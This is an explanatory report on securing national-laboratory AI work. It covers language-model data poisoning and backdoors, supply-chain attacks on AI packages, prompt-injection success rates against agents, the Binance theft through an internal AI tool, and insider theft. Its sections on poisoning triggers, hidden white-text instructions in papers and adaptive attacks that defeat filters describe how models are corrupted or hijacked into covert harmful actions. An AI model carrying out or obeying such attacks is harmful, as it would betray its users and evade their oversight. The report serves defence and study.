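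*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents an outsider would have to plant in training data to corrupt a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the finished model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

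The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were generally too few. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but attacking them took no more planted documents. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

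Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. One earlier experiment used a share of 0.1%, which would mean planting about 155,000 documents of the same length in the largest models' training text. Planting that many would take roughly the effort of a national programme, whereas one person could plant 250 in a few weeks.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Souly and colleagues planted examples that made a model with 8 billion weights answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Whether this worked depended mostly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

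The main experiment tested a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to plant and measure. The researchers did not test whether this backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the main experiment does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

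### Later work on planted text

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments posted on public web pages would get in. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. About 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying those comments then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The researchers put their comments into saved copies of pages, not live sites, and used one published set of filters, so a company with stricter filters might let in far fewer.

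Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary training as an assistant then shrank the gap to 2.6 points. More of the bias remained in the smallest model, which has 65 million weights, where the gap fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

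Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got the opposite result with a different kind of poison. They planted documents in 100 billion tokens of web text that were meant to make an agent run a harmful command when it met a trigger. They trained three models on this text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. With 0.1% poison and a trigger that could occur naturally in an agent's work, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-weight model and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion-weight model. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the larger model.

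The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger, so an ordinary test of ability would have missed the poisoning. This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack, and a 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run.

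Bigger models lost the bias in one experiment but kept the backdoor in the other, probably because the researchers had planted different things. Training as an assistant covers many questions of opinion, which may remove a slight preference for one company. A rule that applies only when a particular trigger appears may never come up in clean training, so nothing would correct it. If this explanation is right, a laboratory cannot rely on later clean training to remove backdoors. Nobody has published such a test on models the size of the leading commercial ones, and none of these experiments used scientific simulations.

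### Attacks on the packages that AI developers install

An approval step for software packages offers little protection if an attacker can also steal the approver's login. In October 2026 attackers exploited a leaked master key for LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. Nobody had revoked the key, and the attackers used it to steal tokens, which work like passwords, for GitHub, where many developers keep their code (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). They then used stolen tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them, according to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

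The malicious release, version 1.107.0, went out through the normal download sites. It could fetch and run further code, and it stole credentials whenever Python, the programming language LiteLLM runs on, started up (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). A researcher who had installed it could therefore lose a password without using LiteLLM.

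A month earlier, attackers had compromised packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI systems. The malware looked for logins to cloud services, source code and the sites that distribute packages, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). An attacker with a victim's login to a distribution site can add malware to the victim's packages and use them to attack whoever installs them.

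States may be behind some of these campaigns. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon linked a surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group and said that AI was helping the group disguise its malware. That does not mean that North Korea attacked LiteLLM or MemTensor, but it is a good reason for the centre to collect samples of malicious packages found at laboratories and not leave them entirely to the cybersecurity teams.

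Model repositories have the same problem. The Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing sites, undetected by the sites' security checks. There is less public evidence of deliberate data poisoning. The IFP mentions Russian-operated websites that produce propaganda to influence AI training data, which is closer to the planted comments than to a hidden backdoor. This record is a reason for a laboratory with limited staff to secure the packages first.

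### What each defence catches

Official guidance is uneven in scope. *AI Data Security*, which the NSA issued in May 2025 with the FBI, CISA and three allied agencies, covers data. Its ten steps, listed in ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025), run from checking sources to deleting data securely and reassessing the risks. The Australian guidance covers the whole supply chain. Its March 2026 revision added advice on quarantining data and testing models' performance, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

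NIST's work is the least complete, although it may matter most to the laboratories. NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt its standard catalogue of federal security controls to particular kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* covers five uses, including predictive models such as the alloy model, but so far consists only of a concept paper and an annotated outline. In the outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST also promises a separate volume of controls for developers. Until NIST publishes the overlays, a laboratory has to choose its own controls from the general catalogue.

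To trace where its data came from, the group should record who ran each simulation, on which machine, with which inputs and code version, and who has changed the file since. The agencies want such records kept in a cryptographically signed database, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*. If a partner's account is found to be compromised, the group can then find and remove everything that came through it. The records don't show whether a genuine partner sent false values.

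For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to find recent additions. But Hu and colleagues found that their most effective poison was ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to detect. In both cases, it helps if staff quarantine new outside data on an isolated machine and test it there before anyone trains on it.

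**Signing and verifying files.** A file's digital fingerprint, or hash, reveals any later change to the file, unless someone replaces the fingerprint too. The group therefore signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed. The group should sign each simulation or checkpoint as soon as it saves the file and keep the key on another machine, because otherwise an attacker who can alter the file can also sign the altered version. The agencies recommend signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge.

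A signature protects a file only from changes made after signing. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that verification misses any change made before the source published the data. Verification also fails when attackers control the signer's account. The LiteLLM attackers, for example, controlled accounts that could approve releases. Newer systems tie each release to a particular code project instead of a password, but Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that a flaw in one of these systems exposed more than 1,500 packages to attack.

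A laboratory could also take a simpler precaution and accept downloaded models only in file formats that hold just numbers and cannot run code, unless someone gives a reason to use another format. The Australian Signals Directorate says these formats rarely have significant drawbacks. Restricting formats would not protect against a backdoor in the numbers, however.

In a reproducible build, two teams turn the same source code into a program on separate machines and compare the results byte for byte. A difference suggests someone has tampered with one of the machines. This would address attacks like the one on SolarWinds's updates. The comparison misses malicious code in the source itself, since both teams would include it in their programs.

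Laboratories can also restrict package installation to an internal store of approved versions, and wait a week or so before approving a new version, because others will often have discovered a malicious release by then. This wait conflicts with the FBI's warning that organisations must patch faster, so security fixes need a separate, quicker review.

Large models are hard to rebuild exactly. Thousands of chips add numbers in slightly different orders, and the rounding errors accumulate, so two training runs usually end with different weights even if nobody has tampered with them. The group therefore has to compare the models' predictions rather than their weights.

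**Cross-checking against clean data.** The Australian Signals Directorate describes training several models on different datasets and comparing their answers. If one partner supplies bad data, models trained on it should disagree with the others. The method fails if every dataset contains the same poisoned data, or if none of the inputs used in the comparison contains a backdoor's trigger. It is also expensive, and the agency accepts that it may not be practical for lower-risk systems.

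If the group finds poisoned data, it should remove the data and train again from the start, or from a checkpoint saved before the data went in. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data takes less compute, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether that works.

**Testing for backdoors.** Detection has improved a good deal since *Sleeper Agents*. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It takes advantage of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

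1. The scanner gives the model the special markers that normally surround a conversation, which can prompt it to repeat fragments of those examples.
2. It picks out suspicious fragments as possible triggers. The exact phrase is often unnecessary, because part of a trigger may also work.
3. It inserts each fragment into other prompts and measures whether the model concentrates on the fragment regardless of the rest, and whether its answers become nearly identical.
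4. It returns a ranked list for a person to examine.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and reported that it was effective and raised few false alarms. But Microsoft had planted the backdoors itself. The scanner works best when a trigger produces one fixed response, so it may miss a backdoor that inserts a different flaw into each program. It also needs the model's weights, so a laboratory can scan a public model it has downloaded but not one that runs in a company's data centre.

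*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports less encouraging results from independent tests of a range of methods on several kinds of backdoor, including one built to avoid detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searching for it was more likely to turn up jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training and also exist in clean models.

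Newer methods examine a model's internal calculations. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close in meaning to a trigger without setting off the backdoor, which could at least give an investigator a subject to look into. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal signals almost perfectly distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts in models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and signals that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A clean scan should therefore count as weak evidence that a model is safe. Reconstructing a trigger and demonstrating that it works provides strong evidence that the model is unsafe.

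Hardware is harder for a laboratory to check than training data or software. Feith told Congress that AI data centres contain servers, firmware and power equipment from very complicated supply chains. He said a supplier's nationality is not enough to show that its equipment is safe, because even a trusted firm such as Taiwan's Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, has a large presence in China. He noted that the Chinese manufacturer Deye remotely disabled its power inverters abroad during a commercial dispute in 2024. That case involved power equipment, not AI chips, but it showed that a supplier can keep control of equipment after selling it.

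Feith wants standards for trusted suppliers and firmware. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations accept only signed firmware and drivers, have each machine check its software as it starts, and manage machines over a separate network. It also advises writing security duties and audit rights into contracts. These measures stop outsiders from replacing firmware but do not help if the manufacturer signs something malicious. A laboratory with chips from two makers can run the same short calculation on both and compare the results. This could expose a chip that calculates wrongly, but not one that secretly copies data.

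### An altered dataset, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. The 200,000 alloy simulations cover 100 families of alloys, with 2,000 simulations each. One family has an average strength of 400 megapascals at the temperature of interest. A partner supplied 500 of that family's simulations, and an attacker using the partner's account raised the strength in each by 8% before uploading them.

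Nothing in the inputs distinguishes the altered simulations from the unaltered ones, so the model predicts roughly the average of all 2,000, which is (1,500 × 400 + 500 × 432) ÷ 2,000 = 408 megapascals. The prediction is 2% too high, enough to rank this family above a rival with a true strength of 404 megapascals, and the laboratory may spend years developing the wrong alloy.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
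| Record of origin | One account supplied all 500 files; no sign that they are false |
| Fingerprints | Nothing, because the attacker altered the values before upload |
| Ordinary accuracy test | Almost nothing; the average shift over all families is 0.02% |
| Backdoor scanner | Nothing; there is no trigger, and this is not a language model |
| Training without the partner's data | 400 instead of 408 for this family |
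| Rerunning 20 simulations from the whole set | About a 5% chance of finding a false value |
| Rerunning 20 simulations from this family | A 99.7% chance of finding a false value |

The last two rows differ so much because false values make up 0.25% of the whole set but 25% of this family. Twenty reruns drawn from the whole set have a 95% chance (0.9975²⁰) of missing every false value, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) for twenty drawn from this family. The group should therefore rerun 20 simulations from every family. Those 2,000 reruns would use 1% of the original computing, or under four days if the full set took a year.

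Training without the partner's data works only if someone compares the models family by family. If repeated training on the same data normally moves a family's average by about 2 megapascals, a difference of 8 megapascals stands out. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) made a similar comparison with language models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean model with the same design, amount of text and schedule, and measured both on clean text.

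The researchers found that the loss of quality grew roughly as C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If training responded smoothly to poison, a would be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers. In a simplified model that they could solve exactly, a was below 2, so small amounts of poison did more harm than a smooth response would predict. But they measured overall quality, which the attack on one alloy family barely changes.

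Either check can fail. If the partner supplied all the data on a family, removing it would leave nothing to compare. If the attacker altered the simulation code that everyone uses, the reruns would reproduce the false values, and only a second program or a physical experiment could reveal the error. One measured sample would not be enough, because a 2% bias is smaller than many models' ordinary errors.

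When a rerun finds false values, the centre should get a copy of the files and the login records before the group deletes the upload and starts again. Errors that all favour one alloy family suggest that the attacker knew which alloys were competing, and few people outside the project would know that.

### The $250 million pilot

IFP has proposed a much larger effort against sleeper agents. The Pentagon and the Department of Commerce would set up an AI Security Office, starting with a $250 million pilot. With the cooperation of leading AI companies, red teams would try to poison the companies' data and later training, while blue teams would test existing tools and look for gaps. The proposal is modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise that exposed weaknesses in military networks and led to the creation of the forerunner of US Cyber Command.

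The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and a branch in Silicon Valley, and would spend about 80% of its money on outside laboratories, start-ups and other contractors. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a multi-year programme costing billions. IFP argues that competition leaves AI companies too busy to solve the problem, and that non-profit research groups are too small to solve it.

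IFP wrote that there were "no known strategies" for detecting, preventing or mitigating sleeper agents, but that part of its case is now out of date. Microsoft's scanner is at least a partial strategy for detection, and careful data records are a partial strategy for prevention. A research programme would still have a great deal to do, because no method in the independent tests reliably revealed a backdoor.

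Another objection is that the government is already working on this. IFP acknowledges that the TrojAI programme of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, addresses "exactly the right problem", but calls it too small and too distant from the leading companies. The NSA's centre also works on the security of training data and models. Expanding either might be quicker than founding an office that needs agreement between two departments. But an intelligence agency may find it harder to persuade companies to let it poison their training runs, even as a test.

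The pilot would also be easy to declare a success, because IFP would judge it partly by the quality of its surveys and of a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined attack. A stricter test would be to give the blue teams an unlabeled mix of clean and poisoned models and publish how many they identify correctly.

For the national laboratories, the proposal's main weakness is that it targets hidden triggers in the most advanced models. The altered alloy data contains no trigger, and the LiteLLM attackers did not need to alter a model. DOE also has no seat on the three-member committee that would oversee the office. A laboratory would probably prevent more harm in the next few years if it used this money to sign its files, control its packages and rerun samples of its simulations. The research would still be worth funding for the models that laboratories get from companies,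 because laboratories cannot inspect those models' training data.

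## Limiting what hijacked AI agents can do

The Department of Energy already runs AI agents across its national laboratories. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, wants to connect them in a broader network, according to Dille (2026) in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*. Gil had described his vision of an "Internet of Science" in November, Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

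Suppose the alloy group sets up an agent. Every night it reads new papers on radiation-resistant metals, picks promising compositions, simulates them on the supercomputer, saves the results in the shared folder and emails the group a summary. It therefore needs web access, a supercomputer login, an email account and permission to write to the folder. A spy might otherwise have to trick or recruit several people to get all of that access. The agent also reads what strangers publish, so a spy can reach it without an account at the laboratory.

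People cannot check everything a hijacked agent does. If it performs 600 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, a person would need five hours to check one hour of its work.

Hijacking an agent means making it act for someone other than its user. An attacker can do this by stealing the user's login or poisoning the model's training data, but the easiest way is often to hide instructions in material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

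### Instructions hidden in a paper

A language model receives the developer's rules, the scientist's request and the text of a paper as one long sequence. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and to treat documents only as information. That training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but no firm barrier separates the user's instructions from the document's text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

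As a harmless example, a paper on steel could include an instruction, in white text on a white page, to end any summary of the paper with a fact about penguins. Human readers would not see it, but the software that extracts the text would pass it to the agent with everything else. If the attack worked, the group's morning email would end with a fact about penguins. A spy would use the same method to request files from the shared folder.

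In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found hidden instructions in 17 preprints by researchers from 14 institutions. Most were meant to make AI reviewers praise the paper. The motive was self-promotion, but a laboratory agent that reads thousands of preprints will encounter such text even if no intelligence service is targeting it.

### How often the attacks work

The security company Gray Swan and its partners published the results of a public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026). The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without giving any sign of it in its final reply to the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

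Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) shows how much the result of an attack depends on the agent's job. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer issues with the model. Anthropic used an automated attacker that adjusted its hidden instructions after each failure.

| Agent's job | Attempts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0% |
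| Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Companies have since released stronger models, which may resist hijacking better. A laboratory should still ask for figures that cover its own kind of agent and many attempts, because the same model's figure was 0% under some conditions and 78.6% under others.

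### The arithmetic of exposure

The risk from hostile documents grows with each one an agent reads, as the risk of a break-in grows with each attempt. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of obeying each document, it has a 63% chance of obeying at least one of 200 (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The table shows the same calculation for the best and worst rates in the competition.

| Hostile documents read | 0.5% chance each | 8.5% chance each |
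|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 50 | 22% | 99% |
| 200 | 63% | Almost 100% |

A filter that removes 90% of hostile documents would cut the 200 to 20 and the risk from 63% to under 10%. That is worth having, but an attacker can cancel the benefit by planting 2,000 documents instead of 200. Filters also block some harmless papers. If the agent reads 50,000 harmless papers a month and the filter blocks 1% of them, someone has to review 500 papers or the group has to do without them.

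The 90% figure is also optimistic if the attacker can study the filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

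Anthropic's figures show that the attempts are not independent, although the table treats them as if they were. If each attempt on the computer-operating agent had a separate 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have had a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and would have been nearly certain to succeed well before 200. Anthropic measured a rate of only 78.6% after 200 attempts, probably because some tasks were easy to hijack and others resisted almost everything. Similarly, 200 copies of one hidden instruction are little more dangerous than a single copy if the model reliably ignores that wording.

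Dependence can also raise the risk. A spy can buy access to the same commercial model, try thousands of wordings in private, and plant only the one that works. That document's chance of success may be far above 0.5%. It may also work on every agent built on that model, so several laboratories could lose control of their agents on the same night. The 63% is therefore a useful warning about repeated exposure, but not a forecast for any particular laboratory. The number of hostile documents that reach the agents is even harder to estimate than the success rate.

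The centre should therefore plan for an agent to obey a hostile instruction sooner or later, and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

### The Binance theft

An attacker who controls a user's computer can misuse an AI tool without hiding instructions in a document. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's own AI tools to get further into its systems. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives this sequence from Binance's incident report:

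1. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
2. In September a false recruiter approached a second engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
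4. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and they then moved on to others.

In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The thieves apparently did not need the keys, because they could submit withdrawals to a service that was allowed to use them. A laboratory that locks up a model's decryption key faces the same danger if an agent can send commands to the program that holds the key.

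Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. The day after the theft, before Binance had published its findings, Eric Schiffer warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive targets (Constantin 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*).

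In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) blames "vibe coding", or having an AI write software from plain-language requests. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. But someone looking for any popular program could have clicked on a similar advertisement, so the incident is weak evidence against AI coding.

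Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He said the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The rest was familiar and, in his words, "none of it required a model": a poisoned package manager, a false recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

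The published sequence of events supports Segal's case better. The thieves may well have used AI to choose targets or write messages, and Landymore suspects they used it for the recruiter's personal photos and videos, but people have run such frauds for years without AI. The internal tool is the part that matters to a laboratory. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so they could have typed requests to the tool as if they were that engineer, with no hostile document for a filter to detect.

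### Accounts and permissions

An agent that works under a scientist's login can do everything the scientist can do, and the logs do not show which of them did it. Each agent should therefore have its own identity, with the name of the person responsible for it. For each job, the laboratory can give that identity a temporary credential that allows access only to what the job requires and expires when the job ends. This takes a lot of administration, especially while the Science Cloud's sites still use dozens of login systems.

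The next step is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a job requires. For the alloy agent, they might look like this:

| Job | Permission | Cost to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Read papers | A daily copy of the journals, with no open web | The newest papers arrive a day late |
| Run simulations | One queue, at most 100 a night | Large searches take several nights |
| Save results | Add files to one folder, but not change or delete any | Staff have to clear up mistakes |
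| Send the summary | Email to the 12 group members only | Someone has to forward it to partners |
| Work with checkpoints or training data | None | Engineers do this themselves |

A hijacked agent could still waste 100 simulations and send the group a misleading email, but it could not steal the model or alter the data that went into it. The limits do have drawbacks, and scientists who find them tiresome will ask for exceptions. The agent's permissions should expire when the project ends, because otherwise it will keep every exception anyone has granted it.

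An agent should also run any code from outside on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the laboratory deletes after use. Segal recommends this for the coding tests that recruiters send, because it works even if nobody notices anything wrong. The virtual machine must not hold passwords or be able to reach the rest of the network, or deleting it afterwards will achieve little.

### Keeping outside text away from secrets

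The original alloy agent was dangerous because it combined three things: it read untrusted text, could open private files, and could send data out. Meta proposed in October 2025 that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these abilities. (Meta counted changing things together with sending data out.)

The group could follow this rule by dividing the work. One agent reads the papers but has no access to files, email or the supercomputer. It fills in a form with the composition, temperature and strength of each alloy, and ordinary software checks that every entry is a number within a sensible range. A second agent sees only the form and runs the simulations. A hidden request for files cannot pass through a field that accepts only numbers. A false strength value still can, so the group has to check that the values are correct.

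This design is harder to apply when the work needs text as well as numbers. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system for more varied tasks. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. Another model, which cannot use tools, reads the documents and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks steps that break the rules, such as sending a private file to an address found on a web page.

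CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That drop seems acceptable at a weapons laboratory, but someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

An agent can leak data through outgoing channels that are easy to overlook. In 2025 the company Aim Security showed that a hostile email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data through the address of an image, which the user's browser fetched without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. A laboratory should therefore block all outside connections from an agent that handles secrets, except the few the agent needs.

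### Approvals, logs and revocation

An agent should need a person's approval before it takes actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending data outside the laboratory, deleting files, publishing a model, changing someone's permissions or starting a physical experiment. The person has to see the real command and its destination, because a hijacked agent may describe them falsely. Successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition left no trace in the agent's final reply, so a normal-looking summary is weak evidence that the agent hasn't been hijacked.

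Approval becomes a weaker safeguard when people have to give it too often. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not show that users were careless, but someone who clicks "yes" that often may not read the next request closely. If an agent asks 40 times a day and each careful check takes two minutes, a scientist spends 80 minutes a day on approvals. Asking three times a day about serious actions will probably protect the laboratory better.

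The laboratory should record every document an agent reads, every command it gives and every permission it uses, and keep the log where the agent cannot change it. Without a record of the documents, an investigator may see that the agent sent a file but not why. The files requested in a hostile document can also show a counter-intelligence officer what the attacker wants and perhaps what the attacker already knows. Like the records of users' questions, these logs need as much protection as the agent's own files.

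Staff need to be able to cut off an agent within minutes when something goes wrong. Thieves were still taking funds from Binance nearly four hours after the first theft, while the company was trying to lock down its systems, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance later rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

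If credentials expired every 15 minutes, a thief could use a stolen credential for only about 150 actions at the alloy agent's pace. Short expiry times would not have been enough at Binance if the thieves still controlled the developers' computers, because they could have stolen new credentials. Staff therefore have to be able to shut off the agent, any other agents it has started, its user's account and the machine at the same time. They should practise doing this, because a sudden stop can ruin a week of simulations or leave a robotic laboratory with a furnace running. Each agent that controls equipment needs a safe state to return to.

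DOE's planned network will make hijacked agents harder to contain. If an agent at Argonne reads a paper containing a hidden malicious instruction and sends its conclusions to an agent at Livermore, the instruction may be passed along with them and arrive from a trusted colleague's address. The Livermore agent should treat that message as outside text and should not gain any permissions from it. This will slow the cooperation between laboratories that the network is meant to enable. DOE could reduce the delay by first connecting agents that exchange only numbers and fixed forms, and allowing free text after people have tried to attack the connection.

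## Vetting people and finding insiders

A laboratory cannot restrict its staff as tightly as it restricts an AI agent, because some of them have to grant access, approve exports and repair the machines that hold the weights. Any of these people could become an insider, meaning someone who misuses legitimate access by choice, under pressure or without realising it.

### How people come to work for a foreign service

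Recruiters usually make harmless requests before they ask for secrets. Suppose a member of the alloy group gives a talk abroad, and a friendly consultant offers $2,000 for a summary of published research. The consultant pays more for a second summary, then asks for the group's unpublished results. By then the scientist has hidden two payments from the laboratory, and the consultant can threaten to reveal them.

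Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a hearing in June 2026 that the Chinese Communist Party works through access, coercion and incentives (*China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). He spoke mostly about political influence on local officials but included university researchers among the targets. Exchanges and partnerships provide the access. Coercion may involve relatives in China, a business that depends on Chinese customers, or immigration problems.

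A foreign service can also plant someone who works for it from the day they apply. Other insiders help a spy without knowing it, like the Binance engineer who thought he was taking a coding test. A background check may expose a planted applicant, but it can't catch an employee whom a service recruits five years later. Engineers who might fall for a fake recruiter need training to spot one, and scientists whose families are under pressure need someone they can safely tell.

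### The engineer who copied Google's documents

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains large AI models. In May 2022 he began copying text from confidential files into the Notes program on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The conversion got them past the software Google used to detect confidential files leaving its network, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

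Over about a year, a former Google engineer took more than 2,000 pages on the company's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped him, because 2,000 pages make a small file.

Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said he uploaded more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

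Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Google locked Ding out in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his company to investors in China. Google had missed a chance to catch him a few weeks earlier. According to the indictment, it noticed an upload that Ding made from China, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, but he still had the documents from the previous year.

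| Date | What Ding did | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| From May 2022 | Uploaded PDFs to a personal cloud account | Blocking personal accounts on machines with sensitive files |
| June 2022 | Discussed a senior job with a Chinese start-up | A yearly declaration of outside work, if he had answered honestly |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Spent five months in China, partly raising money | Comparing travel reports with login locations |
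| November 2023 | Presented his own company in Beijing | A search of public records on staff with sensitive access |
| December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge in California while he was in China | Comparing door records with login locations |
| December 2023 | Signed the statement about deleted files | Checking his earlier uploads before the interview |

Such a table is easy to draw up in hindsight, but thousands of honest Google engineers also travel to China, talk to start-ups and upload PDFs. The badge record is the best of these clues because there are few innocent reasons for an employee's badge to be used in California while he is in Beijing.

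Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not legally qualify as trade secrets, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files and Google labelled its secrets inconsistently. The jury disagreed, but a laboratory should still take these weaknesses seriously. If 160,000 people may open a file, it won't look suspicious when one of them does, and a prosecutor will have a harder time proving that the file was secret.

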